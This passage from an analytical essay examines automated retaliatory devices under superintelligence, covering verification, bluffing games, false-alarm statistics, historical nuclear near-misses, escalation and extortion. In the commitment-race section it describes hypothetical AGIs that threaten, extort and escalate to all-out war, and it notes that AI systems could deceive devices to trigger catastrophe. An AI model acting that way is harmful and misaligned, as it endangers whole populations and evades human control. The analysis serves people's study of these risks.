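Another approach is to narrow the negative claim. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes "verification zones" for weapons. Inspectors would examine only the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those governing the use of force, and anti-tamper measures would protect the code from later changes. For a retaliatory device, the zone could be the path from the sensors to the payload. Inspectors would check that nothing else connects to that path, which is much easier than searching everywhere for a switch. This check would not rule out a switch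 that worked through the path itself, such as a forged all-clear message, or interceptors that could shoot down the owner's weapons after launch.

Daley concludes that arms controllers will never fully prove the negative and should try to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. This advice helps less here, because a hidden off switch may leave no trace until the owner uses it. Politics can also magnify small doubts. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban seized on the possibility of muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. A leader who wanted to attack could seize on a possible off switch in the same way.

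### Bluffing

An owner might build an imitation instead of a real device. If the rival cannot tell them apart, the imitation deters just as well and cannot destroy anyone by accident. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state might use disinformation to understate its progress towards superintelligence so that rivals do not sabotage it. The owner of a retaliatory device would instead be tempted to exaggerate what the device can do.

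The following game shows what happens when the rival understands this. The owner secretly builds either a real device or an identical-looking imitation, and the rival then decides whether to attack. In the illustrative payoffs, a real device lowers the owner's peacetime payoff by 5 because of the risk of accidents. For simplicity, the rival ignores that risk.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
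|---|---|---|
| Real device | Owner −5, rival 0 | Owner −101, rival −100 |
| Imitation | Owner 0, rival 0 | Owner −100, rival 10 |

The owner does better with an imitation than with a real device, whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out, so it assumes the device is an imitation and attacks. It would also attack an owner that had built a real device, because it couldn't tell the difference.

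Bluffing can succeed if some owners would build a real device anyway, for example because they value revenge. Let *q* be the chance that the device is real. The rival expects 10(1 − q) − 100q from attacking, which is positive only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the rival thinks 20% of owners are vengeful, it expects to lose 12 by attacking, so it holds back and the cautious owners can safely bluff. If it thinks only 5% are vengeful, it expects to gain 4.5 and attacks, but one time in 20 the device will be real and both sides will be ruined.

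A display that requires a large sacrifice does not solve this problem, because a bluffer would also give up almost anything to avoid losing 100 in an attack. Patell and Guest find the same pattern in a related game, where a state tries to show that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. An aggressive state is just as willing as a peaceful one to make an upfront sacrifice, so the sacrifice does not show which kind of state it is.

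Inspection works better because it makes bluffing riskier without penalizing an honest owner. Suppose an inspection exposes an imitation with probability *d* and never rejects a real device. If the rival holds back whenever the device passes, the owner loses 100*d* on average with an imitation and 5 with a real device, so the owner prefers the real device if *d* is above 5%. Even a fairly poor inspection could therefore support honesty, provided the rival trusts a pass. If the rival still expects a bluff, it will attack anyway, and the owner has no reason to build a real device.

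The most convincing imitation would be a real device with a secret off switch. Its weapons, sensors and software could all be genuine, and it could pass every inspection that missed the switch. The owner could also use the switch to stop many accidental firings. To rule out this bluff, inspectors would have to be good at proving that no such switch exists, which is the part of inspection they find hardest.

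The inspection also has to expose a larger share of imitations when an accident would do more harm. If the risk of accidents reduced the owner's payoff by 30 instead of 5, as it might with a doomsday payload, the inspection would have to expose at least 30% of imitations. Similarly, pimpale expects more suspicion that extremely self-destructive weapons, such as cobalt bombs on the owner's own territory, are bluffs.

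## The risk that the device fires by accident

An owner is tempted to bluff because a real device might fire when nobody has attacked. Every nuclear power faces a similar problem, because it wants its weapons always to launch when its leaders give the order and never to launch otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) explains why no state can fully have both. If leaders let junior commanders launch without asking, the country can respond quickly to an attack, but fewer people can stop a mistaken launch. Requiring several approvals makes mistakes less likely, but it gives an enemy more time to destroy the weapons or kill the people who approve their use. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that American commands "have been asked to do the impossible" (reproduced in *Sagan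 on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

An automated device should always fire after the kind of attack it is meant to answer and never at any other time. Because it fires without a human or AI giving the order, the balance between failing to fire and firing by accident depends largely on how much evidence its trigger requires.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a device combines its sensor readings into a single score and fires if the score passes a threshold. In a typical year, the most alarming harmless event scores about 50, while a real attack scores about 100. Both scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall within 10 points of their average. The last column uses the earlier formula for how big a prize would justify an attack, with damage of 100, an attack cost of 1 and a 90% chance that the device survives.

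| Threshold | Chance of a false trigger each year | Chance of missing a real attack | Prize that would justify an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 898 |
| 75 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 857 |
| 80 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 738 |
| 85 | 0.02% | 7% | 531 |
| 90 | 0.003% | 16% | 316 |

Each step down the table makes false triggers rarer and missed attacks more common. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 makes a false trigger about 40 times less likely, and a rival that would gain 200 from a successful attack still has good reason to hold back. An owner can therefore accept some missed attacks, unless the rival stands to gain so much that it would attack in the hope of going undetected.

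The people who run the American missile-warning system face the same choice. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated its failures, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that its satellites look for the heat of missile engines, but that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences to assess detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in those two years reached the next stage, which brings in senior officers, and none reached the last stage, which brings in the president. The system can be this sensitive because people check its alarms before anyone fires a weapon.

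### How many firings would be mistakes?

Even a very low rate of false triggers can be high compared with the rate of real attacks. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a real attack and *f* the yearly chance of a false trigger. If the device always fires when attacked, and both chances are small, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular firing answers a real attack:

a / (a + f)

If real attacks and false signals each come once in 1,000 years, half of all firings are mistakes (0.001 / 0.002), even though the device fires by mistake only once in 1,000 years.

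The better the device deters attacks, the larger the share of its firings that are mistakes. Suppose it prevents nine attacks out of ten, so that a real one comes only once in 10,000 years. If it also fires by mistake ten times in that period, 10 out of every 11 firings are mistakes. This does not make the device a bad idea, since there are fewer attacks and the same number of mistakes as before. But anyone who sees a very effective device preparing to fire should suspect an error first, which is a reason to want a way of stopping it.

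### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, falsely showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Earlier false warnings had looked odd, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that this one had all the signs of an all-out attack and also appeared at three other command posts. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, although he was not aboard.

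The attack was a simulation that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow fed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The alarm ended when officers found that other warning systems had detected no launches.

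The former CIA director Robert Gates recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive links this story to the November alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates it to the following June.

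On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, from PBS, says the displays went from two missiles to none and then to 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognised the error within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different figures. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same way to find the fault, and the false warning recurred, sending the crews back to their bombers.

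On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile launches, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar showed nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellite system.

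Petrov's assessment was correct, but the Soviet Union probably would not have launched if he had got it wrong. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) disputes the many accounts that credit him with saving the world. It argues that the satellites were still being tested, that their data did not yet feed into launch decisions, and that a higher command centre would have checked the report against other sensors. The article is polemical and relies heavily on one retired general, but its conclusion fits Pavel Podvig's view that the Soviets planned to absorb an attack before retaliating.

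### Would a fixed rule have fired?

Whether a machine would have turned these alarms into a catastrophe depends on its rule. The table applies three possible rules to each alarm.

| Alarm | Fires when the warning display shows an attack | Fires when satellites and radar both detect missiles | Fires after nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Almost certainly | No, if it reads the sensors directly | No |
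| June 1980 | Probably | No, if it reads the sensors directly | No |
| September 1983 | Only if five missiles are enough | No | No |

Perimeter follows the rule in the last column. Even without human operators, it would not have fired, because nothing had exploded. Herman Kahn's computer, which waited for five explosions, would not have fired either. The American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 is closer to the first column, because it would have had to act on a warning before any missile landed.

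The second rule is safe only if it uses sensor readings that have not passed through the faulty part of the system. In 1979 the false data came from inside NORAD's computers, so a device that took its information from those computers might have seen several kinds of sensor appear to agree.

Comparing raw readings from separate sensors showed that all three alarms were false, and a machine can make that comparison. People also noticed signs that a designer might not have thought to include in the rule, such as the strangely small size of the apparent attack in 1983 and the random numbers in 1980. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, warned President Carter to expect more false alerts, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible response.

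Experts disagree about how reassuring this is. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Sagan argued that the same alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who judge whether the country is under attack should not be the ones who respond, whereas an automatic device does both jobs.

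### Sensors that detect explosions can fail too

The three alarms show that waiting for explosions avoids some mistakes, but they are little evidence of how often explosion sensors fail. The United States built a network of these sensors in the 1960s, as Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* describes. Three sensors stood in a triangle around each of about 100 cities and military sites, far enough apart that one bomb should not destroy them all. Each sensor sent a steady tone along a commercial telephone or telegraph line. It sent a different signal if it detected the heat of a nuclear explosion, but lightning would not set it off.

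In 1968 an American B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. Wentworth, a contributor to a website about Cold War communications, passed on a story that the aircraft hit a bomb-alarm cable, which sent the United States a false report of a nuclear explosion. Meanwhile the base had cut off outgoing communications. The story is second-hand and apparently uncorroborated, but if it is true, a single accident produced both signs of attack that Perimeter checks for: a report of an explosion and a break in contact.

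Perimeter would still not have fired, because leaders have to activate it first, and neither would a device that required several explosions in different places. But a designer who assumed that false explosion reports and communications failures were independent would have badly underestimated the risk. If each occurs without an attack on one day in 10,000, independently of the other, both occur on the same day about once in 270,000 years. If one false explosion report in 100 comes from an accident that also cuts communications, both occur together about once in 2,700 years.

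Communications can also fail when leaders already expect an attack. In the Washington Star article *4-Minute Nightmare*, Fryklund (1962) reported that at the height of the Berlin crisis in late 1961, signals at the headquarters of the American bomber force suggested that the country might be under attack. Around the world, bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs rushed to their runways. The alert lasted four minutes and revealed a flaw in military communications.

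### The aircraft that matched the criteria

Hammond and colleagues' example of the British aircraft that an American missile defence system shot down in 2003 shows how a rule can lead to disaster even when everyone follows it. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer of an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself, received no answer, and so launched a missile.

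Several safeguards had failed. The Tornado's identification system probably had a power fault that the pilots did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of identification. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked information about the wider airspace. The British inquiry thought that the poor communications might also explain the missing codes.

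The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry said they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

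This happened more than once. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, but also two friendly aircraft, one British and one American. Two of the 11 shootdowns were therefore mistakes, in a war where real missiles were fairly common. In peacetime, when real attacks are much rarer, a larger share of an equally error-prone trigger's firings would be mistakes. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the Patriot systems had too much autonomy, and that this had probably contributed to the accidents.

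A Patriot battery has to destroy an incoming missile before it hits, but a retaliatory device that can survive the attack can spend hours gathering evidence. It may still misinterpret silence, as the Patriot crew did when they took the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile, because a fail-deadly device treats silence from its owner as a sign of attack.

### From a yearly risk to a lifetime risk

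A risk that looks small for one year can become large over the life of a device. If the chance of a false trigger is *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Yearly risk | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

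A superintelligence might plan much further ahead than a government does. To keep the total risk of accidental firing below 1% over a million years, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about one in 100 million.

The total risk of an accidental firing stays small if the device keeps getting safer. A yearly risk that starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years adds up to only about 1.5%, however long the device remains in service. But the owner has to keep improving the device to halve the risk, and any way of changing it also makes tampering easier.

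The risk will also vary from year to year. Blair wrote that nobody could know the chance of Perimeter launching by accident, but that it clearly rises in a crisis. Suppose the risk is 0.01% in an ordinary year and 2% in a crisis year, and one year in 20 is a crisis year. The average risk is then about 0.11% a year, and more than 90% of it comes from crisis years. Long quiet periods would therefore lead the owner to underestimate the risk.

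It is very hard to show that a yearly risk is as low as 0.1%. Perimeter has been in service for almost 42 years without firing. Even with a yearly risk of 7%, it would have had about a 5% chance of lasting that long without an accident, so its record does not confidently rule out any risk below 7%. Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without an accident. Perimeter's record is even weaker evidence because the system is not normally activated.

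An owner could gather evidence faster by running 1,000 triggers for three years with no payload attached. This would expose random faults, such as bad chips. But all the triggers would run during the same three years, so the test would cover only three years of wars, natural disasters and political crises.

### When does the device do more harm than good?

A device that makes attacks less likely can still increase the harm to expect, because it adds a risk of accidents and may make each catastrophe worse. Count the harm of an ordinary war as 1. Let *a₀* be the yearly chance of an attack without the device, *a₁* the chance with it, and *f* the chance of a false trigger. Let *m* be how many times worse any firing is than an ordinary war. Without the device, the expected harm each year is *a₀*. With it, the expected harm is *m*(*a₁* + *f*). The device lowers expected harm only if

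m(a₁ + f) < a₀

Suppose that the device cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.05%, adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an accidental firing, and makes any firing five times as bad as an ordinary war. Catastrophes then fall from one in 200 years to about one in 670. But expected yearly harm rises by half, from the equivalent of 0.005 ordinary wars to 0.0075 (5 × 0.0015).

Rearranging the condition gives the highest accident risk at which the device is still worth having:

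f < a₀/m − a₁

| How much worse a firing is than an ordinary war | The yearly accident risk must be below |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.45%, or once in about 220 years |
| 2 times | 0.2%, or once in 500 years |
| 5 times | 0.05%, or once in 2,000 years |
| 10 times or more | No risk is low enough |

In the last row, even a device with a perfect trigger does not reduce the expected harm, because it makes attacks ten times rarer but at least ten times worse. Kahn's Doomsday Machine belongs in this row, since in the earlier example it made war ten times rarer but 30 times deadlier.

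The device is easier to justify when an attack is more likely. In a crisis with a 10% chance of attack, a device that cuts the chance to 1% but makes any firing five times as bad as an attack without it is worth having if its accident risk during the crisis is below 1%. This favors keeping the device off until a crisis, as Perimeter normally is, although false triggers are also most likely during a crisis.

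An owner that counts only its own losses might build a device that raises the world's expected harm. Suppose that a firing is twice as bad as an ordinary war for the owner but five times as bad for the world. With the original figures, the device lowers the owner's expected harm from 0.005 to 0.003 but raises the world's to 0.0075. The world's figure would be higher still if one false firing could set off a rival's device.

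### Could a superintelligence build better sensors?

Supporters of automation could reply that these accidents came from primitive equipment. Engineers found ways to prevent most of them from recurring. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate $16 million centre for testing software off the live system, and new test messages that no longer looked like attack warnings. A superintelligence could go much further by comparing readings from many kinds of sensor, checking its software for errors like the one in NORAD's messages, and examining the raw data in seconds.

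Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error at once. In the example with a single score, suppose improved sensors raise the average score of a real attack from 100 to 130, while harmless events still score about 50. With a threshold of 90, the device would miss only 0.003% of attacks, and it would have a 0.003% chance of a false trigger each year, or about one false trigger in 30,000 years. The always/never conflict would remain but would hardly matter.

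That figure assumes that the bell curve is accurate even for very unusual events. The risk of accidental firing is at least the chance of an event outside the model that looks exactly like an attack, however well the sensors handle everything else. A flaw shared by many units sets a minimum risk in the same way.

A superintelligence should be able to keep some rare events from setting off the device. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with roughly 30 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A superintelligence would know about meteors and could distinguish such an explosion from a nuclear one, for example by the lack of nuclear radiation. It could prepare in the same way for any event that it can predict or simulate.

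False alarms caused by novel events are harder to prevent. GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but it did not think every false alarm could be prevented. In March 1980 the Soviets launched four missiles from submarines as a training exercise, and one of them seemed to be heading towards the United States. GAO thought something similar could happen again, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". A superintelligence would foresee more exceptions than NORAD's engineers did, but its rivals would be inventing weapons and technologies that nobody had seen before.

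Those new weapons also make it harder to set narrow criteria. The Patriot's designers could have avoided the Tornado accident by focusing its criteria on the missiles Iraq was known to have, but the owner of a retaliatory device may not know what a rival superintelligence has built. Criteria broad enough to cover unfamiliar attacks will also match more harmless events, while with narrower criteria the rival may find an attack they don't cover.

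Even perfect sensors also can't always show what an event means. If one of a country's own bombs exploded by accident, they would correctly detect a nuclear explosion on its territory. If a rival's commander launched a few missiles without permission, they would correctly detect an attack from that rival. Retaliating might be a terrible mistake in both cases, and avoiding it would require information about people's intentions.

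Deliberate fakes don't happen at random. A sensor might give a false reading only once in a million years of ordinary operation, but someone who has learned to deceive it can do so whenever they like.

The benefit of better sensors therefore depends on where the accident risk comes from. With the figures above, the device is worth having only if the yearly risk is below 0.05%. Suppose that ordinary faults account for 0.08 percentage points of the original 0.1%, and novel or faked events for the other 0.02. Sensors that eliminated the ordinary faults would then make the device worth having, with expected harm of 0.0035 instead of 0.005. But if novel and faked events account for 0.06 percentage points, the device still does more harm than good, even without ordinary faults. The owner can estimate the risk of ordinary faults by testing, but has no comparable test for events nobody has thought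 of or fakes that an enemy is keeping secret.

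## Escalation when rivals build such devices

A retaliatory device that is fairly safe by itself may become more dangerous once a rival reacts to it. The rival might attack before the device is ready, or build one of its own that interacts with the first in ways neither owner planned.

### Attacking before the device works

A country cannot rely on a device it is still building, so its rival may see the construction period as the last chance to attack safely. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, writes that if one side is about to finish a superweapon, the other may want to attack now. Both might prefer a deal in which the builder accepts payment for promising not to use the weapon, but nothing would hold the builder to that promise afterwards. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this mechanism underlies both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks,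 and that large, rapid shifts in power can set it off.

Suppose B starts building a device in year 0, A discovers it in year 1, and the device begins to work in year 3. The table shows A's expected losses, using illustrative numbers.

| Period | A attacks | A holds back, and B only ever retaliates | A holds back, and B also makes demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3, during construction | 10 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
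| After year 3, when the device works | 100 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

A loses 10 by attacking early, because B can still do some damage with its other weapons. If A waits, it risks a false trigger, which would mean a loss of 100. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a false trigger over a century is 9.5%, so A expects to lose 9.5 and does slightly better by waiting. But if A also expects B to use the device to extract concessions worth 5, attacking early is better. After year 3 it is too late to attack early, so A has two years to decide.

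A device that B will use only for retaliation therefore gives a peaceful rival much less reason to attack. But A has to guess how B will use it. The calculation also assumes that one attack ends the project for good. If A had to attack twice, it would lose 20, which is worse than living with the device.

B could try to avoid an attack by building in secret. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows with a formal model that peace prevails when a rival can see a military build-up perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the build-up. This works because new weapons take time to build, which leaves the rival time to strike (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance). If a state can hide its build-up, it may be tempted to finish it and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.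 In the example with demands, A should attack if it is more than 69% sure that B is building a device (10 ÷ 14.5). If A would lose 50 from the device instead of 14.5, a suspicion of just over 20% would be enough.

There are reasons to expect restraint when a rival builds such a device. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as developing AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is probably too unreliable to justify a war. These arguments are weaker for a retaliatory device, which does not look harmless and may have fewer sites. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States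 risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis was urgent partly because some of the Soviet missiles in Cuba were not yet ready to fire.

Rivals have reason not to attack a country for automating a large arsenal, because automation changes little. They already face probable retaliation, and attacking the construction site would provoke retaliation with the existing weapons. A country with no other deterrent wants a device most and is also in the most danger of being attacked while building it.

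### Two lists of forbidden acts

Once a device works, its owner may want it to prevent more than a first strike, and adding another forbidden act to the trigger may take little work. Herman Kahn's imagined Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was an extreme case, triggered by violations of a criminal code written for the Soviet Union. Kahn expected "a rather hectic race" between the two powers to publish a code first. He wrote that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

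Suppose the American machine starts enforcing this rule on Monday. If the Soviets then switch on theirs, the world ends. If they don't, they have to obey the American code indefinitely. Each side therefore has a strong reason to finish first, even if that means less time to test the machine for errors. If both machines switch on at the same moment, each detects a violation and the world ends.

Owners could avoid this conflict by limiting what triggers their devices. Two devices that respond only to nuclear attacks on their owners' territory are compatible, because neither fires unless someone attacks or a device malfunctions. They conflict when they also respond to what a rival does elsewhere, such as in disputed territory or its own laboratories. An owner might still add such triggers if it feared its rival would do so first.

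### Commitment races

Kahn's race to publish is an example of a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself first so that the other has to adapt. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could happen between AI systems that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten others who might give in and usually give in to credible threats themselves.

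His simplest illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both drivers do it at once, they crash.

Being first in this sense depends on what each agent knows as well as when it commits. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Learning more about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives agents a reason to commit while they still know very little.

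Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide early on to punish bullies heavily, but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable bargain. Suppose the two are dividing 100 units of energy, and that A could use all 100 but B could use at most 50. (These numbers are not Kokotajlo's.)

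| Definition | How it divides the energy | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Makes the product of the two gains as large as possible | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives each the same fraction of the most it could use | 67 | 33 |

If A follows the second definition and B the first, A asks for 67 and B asks for 50, which leaves 17 units in dispute. Each considers its own demand fair and the other's a form of bullying. They would be fighting over those 17 units if they ended up in all-out war, as the AGIs in Kokotajlo's story do when they meet many years after making their commitments.

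One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that an agent is under pressure to commit early, before it has finished that thinking. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster. That might help with the 17 units, but it seems unlikely to help with two codes that forbid each other's machines.

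It is therefore unclear whether superintelligences could avoid commitment races, but fixed devices would make such races more dangerous. Two agents who discovered that their commitments conflicted might still be able to negotiate, unless they had handed those commitments to machines that nobody could stop.

### Extortion

The same device can serve for deterrence or extortion, depending on what triggers it. A device that fires if its owner is attacked protects what the owner already has, while one that fires unless a rival hands something over is used to take what belongs to the rival. Kokotajlo notes that a victim can escape extortion by credibly committing, before the threat arrives, not to give in.

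Whether this removes the incentive to make threats depends on what carrying them out would cost the extorter. Suppose it demands 30 and would lose *L* if an unstoppable device fired. If the target refuses with probability *r*, the extorter expects

30(1 − r) − Lr

This is positive only if *r* is below 30/(30 + *L*). With a doomsday payload, *L* might be 100, and the threat would not be worth making if there were even a 24% chance of refusal. With a payload that harms almost nobody but the target, *L* might be 5, and the threat would be worth making unless the target was at least 86% likely to refuse.

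Refusing also carries a risk for the target, because some extorters will not know about its policy or will not care. Suppose a target known to pay is threatened half the time and loses 30 each time, for an average loss of 15. A target known to refuse is threatened less often but loses 100 each time, so refusing is better only if its chance of being threatened is below 15%. The case for refusing is stronger if an extorter that has been paid once will come back for more.

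An agent that ignored every threat would also ignore a threat to retaliate for a first strike, so nobody could deter it. The agent has to resist extortion while still responding to deterrence, and rivals may disagree about which threats are which. For instance, A might consider "stop building your device or we will attack" self-defence, while B considers it extortion. Refusing to give in therefore reduces the incentive to make threats but does not reliably remove it.

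### Devices that set each other off

If A's device fires at B by mistake, B's sensors will correctly detect an attack, and B's device will fire back. An error in A's device thus ruins both countries, even though B's device worked as designed.

Suppose each device has a 0.1% chance of a false trigger each year. If only B has a device, the chance that it hits A by mistake within a century is about 9.5%. If both have devices and either sets off the other, A also suffers when its own device misfires, so its risk rises to about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If the two devices never reacted to each other, the chance that both would fire by mistake within the century would be less than 1%. If any device that fired set off all the others, the risk over a century would be 39% with five devices and 63% with ten.

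A false firing by one device might not set off the other, either because it is too small to meet the other's trigger conditions or because the other device classifies it as an accident. If each device responded to only half of the other's false firings, the risk to each country would be about 14% instead of 18%. But a payload large enough to deter a rival will usually also set off the rival's device.

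The devices could also affect each other before either fires. Suppose each becomes more sensitive when it detects that the other is on higher alert. A false alarm then raises device A's alert level, device B responds, and device A's sensors register that response as further evidence of an attack.

Financial markets have already had feedback of this kind. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. American regulators later reported that an investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which increased the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Futures prices began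 to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

The market comparison fits changes in alert level better than decisions to fire. Trading programs respond to tiny changes in price, whereas a device that fires only after several nuclear explosions would not respond to small disturbances, so runaway feedback is less likely. In other ways the market was safer. The exchange could stop both sides at once, but rivals have no third party that can do this. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and nobody can undo a nuclear strike. Finally, the trading programs had interacted every day, while two retaliatory devices might first interact in a real crisis.

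An outsider could start the exchange deliberately. American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the flash crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists dispute how much they contributed to the crash.

A third country that wanted to ruin two rivals would have to fool only one of their devices. If it had an independent 10% chance of fooling each, its chance of starting the exchange would be 19%. It could also attack one country for real and plant evidence against the other. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could enable widespread deception, including by third parties, making miscalculation in a crisis more likely.

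Most countries would gain little from this, since fallout and ruined harvests could reach them too. That risk offers some protection against governments, but less against a terrorist group or an AI system that does not depend on harvests.

### Harm just below the threshold

A rival that knows exactly what sets off a device can do anything short of that without triggering it. Suppose the device fires if its owner loses at least 10% of its industry within a year. A rival that destroys 9% of what remains each year will never set it off, but after ten years the owner will have only 39% of its industry left.

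The owner could instead count all losses since a fixed date. This would limit the total damage the rival could do without triggering the device, but once losses neared that limit, a minor incident might trigger it.

Delaney describes a similar problem with threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. A country could expand its computing power and its training runs so gradually that its rival never saw a clear moment to act. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would. Delaney adds that a country can respond in small steps, which shows its rival where the limits are before a major war begins.

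A device could copy the first of these by keeping its threshold secret. Suppose a rival gains 1 for each unit of harm it does, and loses 100 if the device fires. If it knows that the threshold is 50, it can safely do 49 units of harm. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, doing *x* units of harm has an *x*% chance of firing the device, and the rival's expected gain is

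x(1 − x/100) − 100(x/100) = −x²/100

If the device fires at a secret threshold of harm, a rival's expected payoff from doing harm is negative, however little it does. Moving in small steps doesn't help, because each step that fails to set off the device makes the next one more likely to. But a secret threshold could also turn a border skirmish into a catastrophe, because even a single unit of accidental harm has a 1% chance of setting off the device.

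Responding in small steps is safer and does not need an automatic device. Gradual harm leaves the owner's leaders alive, in communication and able to choose a suitable response, which only a sudden, devastating attack would prevent. The owner can therefore leave attacks below the device's threshold to its ordinary forces, if those forces are strong enough. A country too weak to do that will be tempted to lower the threshold, which brings back the problems of wider triggers.

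### How assured retaliation can calm a crisis

The main argument that these devices could prevent escalation is that they make waiting safer. If each side knows that it can retaliate whatever happens, neither has to strike first for fear of losing its forces.

Suppose that A would lose 100 if B attacked first. If A attacked first, it would destroy most of B's weapons and lose only 20. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B is about to attack. If A waits, it loses 100*p* on average, so it should attack if *p* is above 20%. Now suppose B gets a device that makes retaliation nearly certain, so that A would lose 95 by attacking first. A should then attack only if *p* is above 95%. B can work this out too, so it has less reason to attack out of fear of A.

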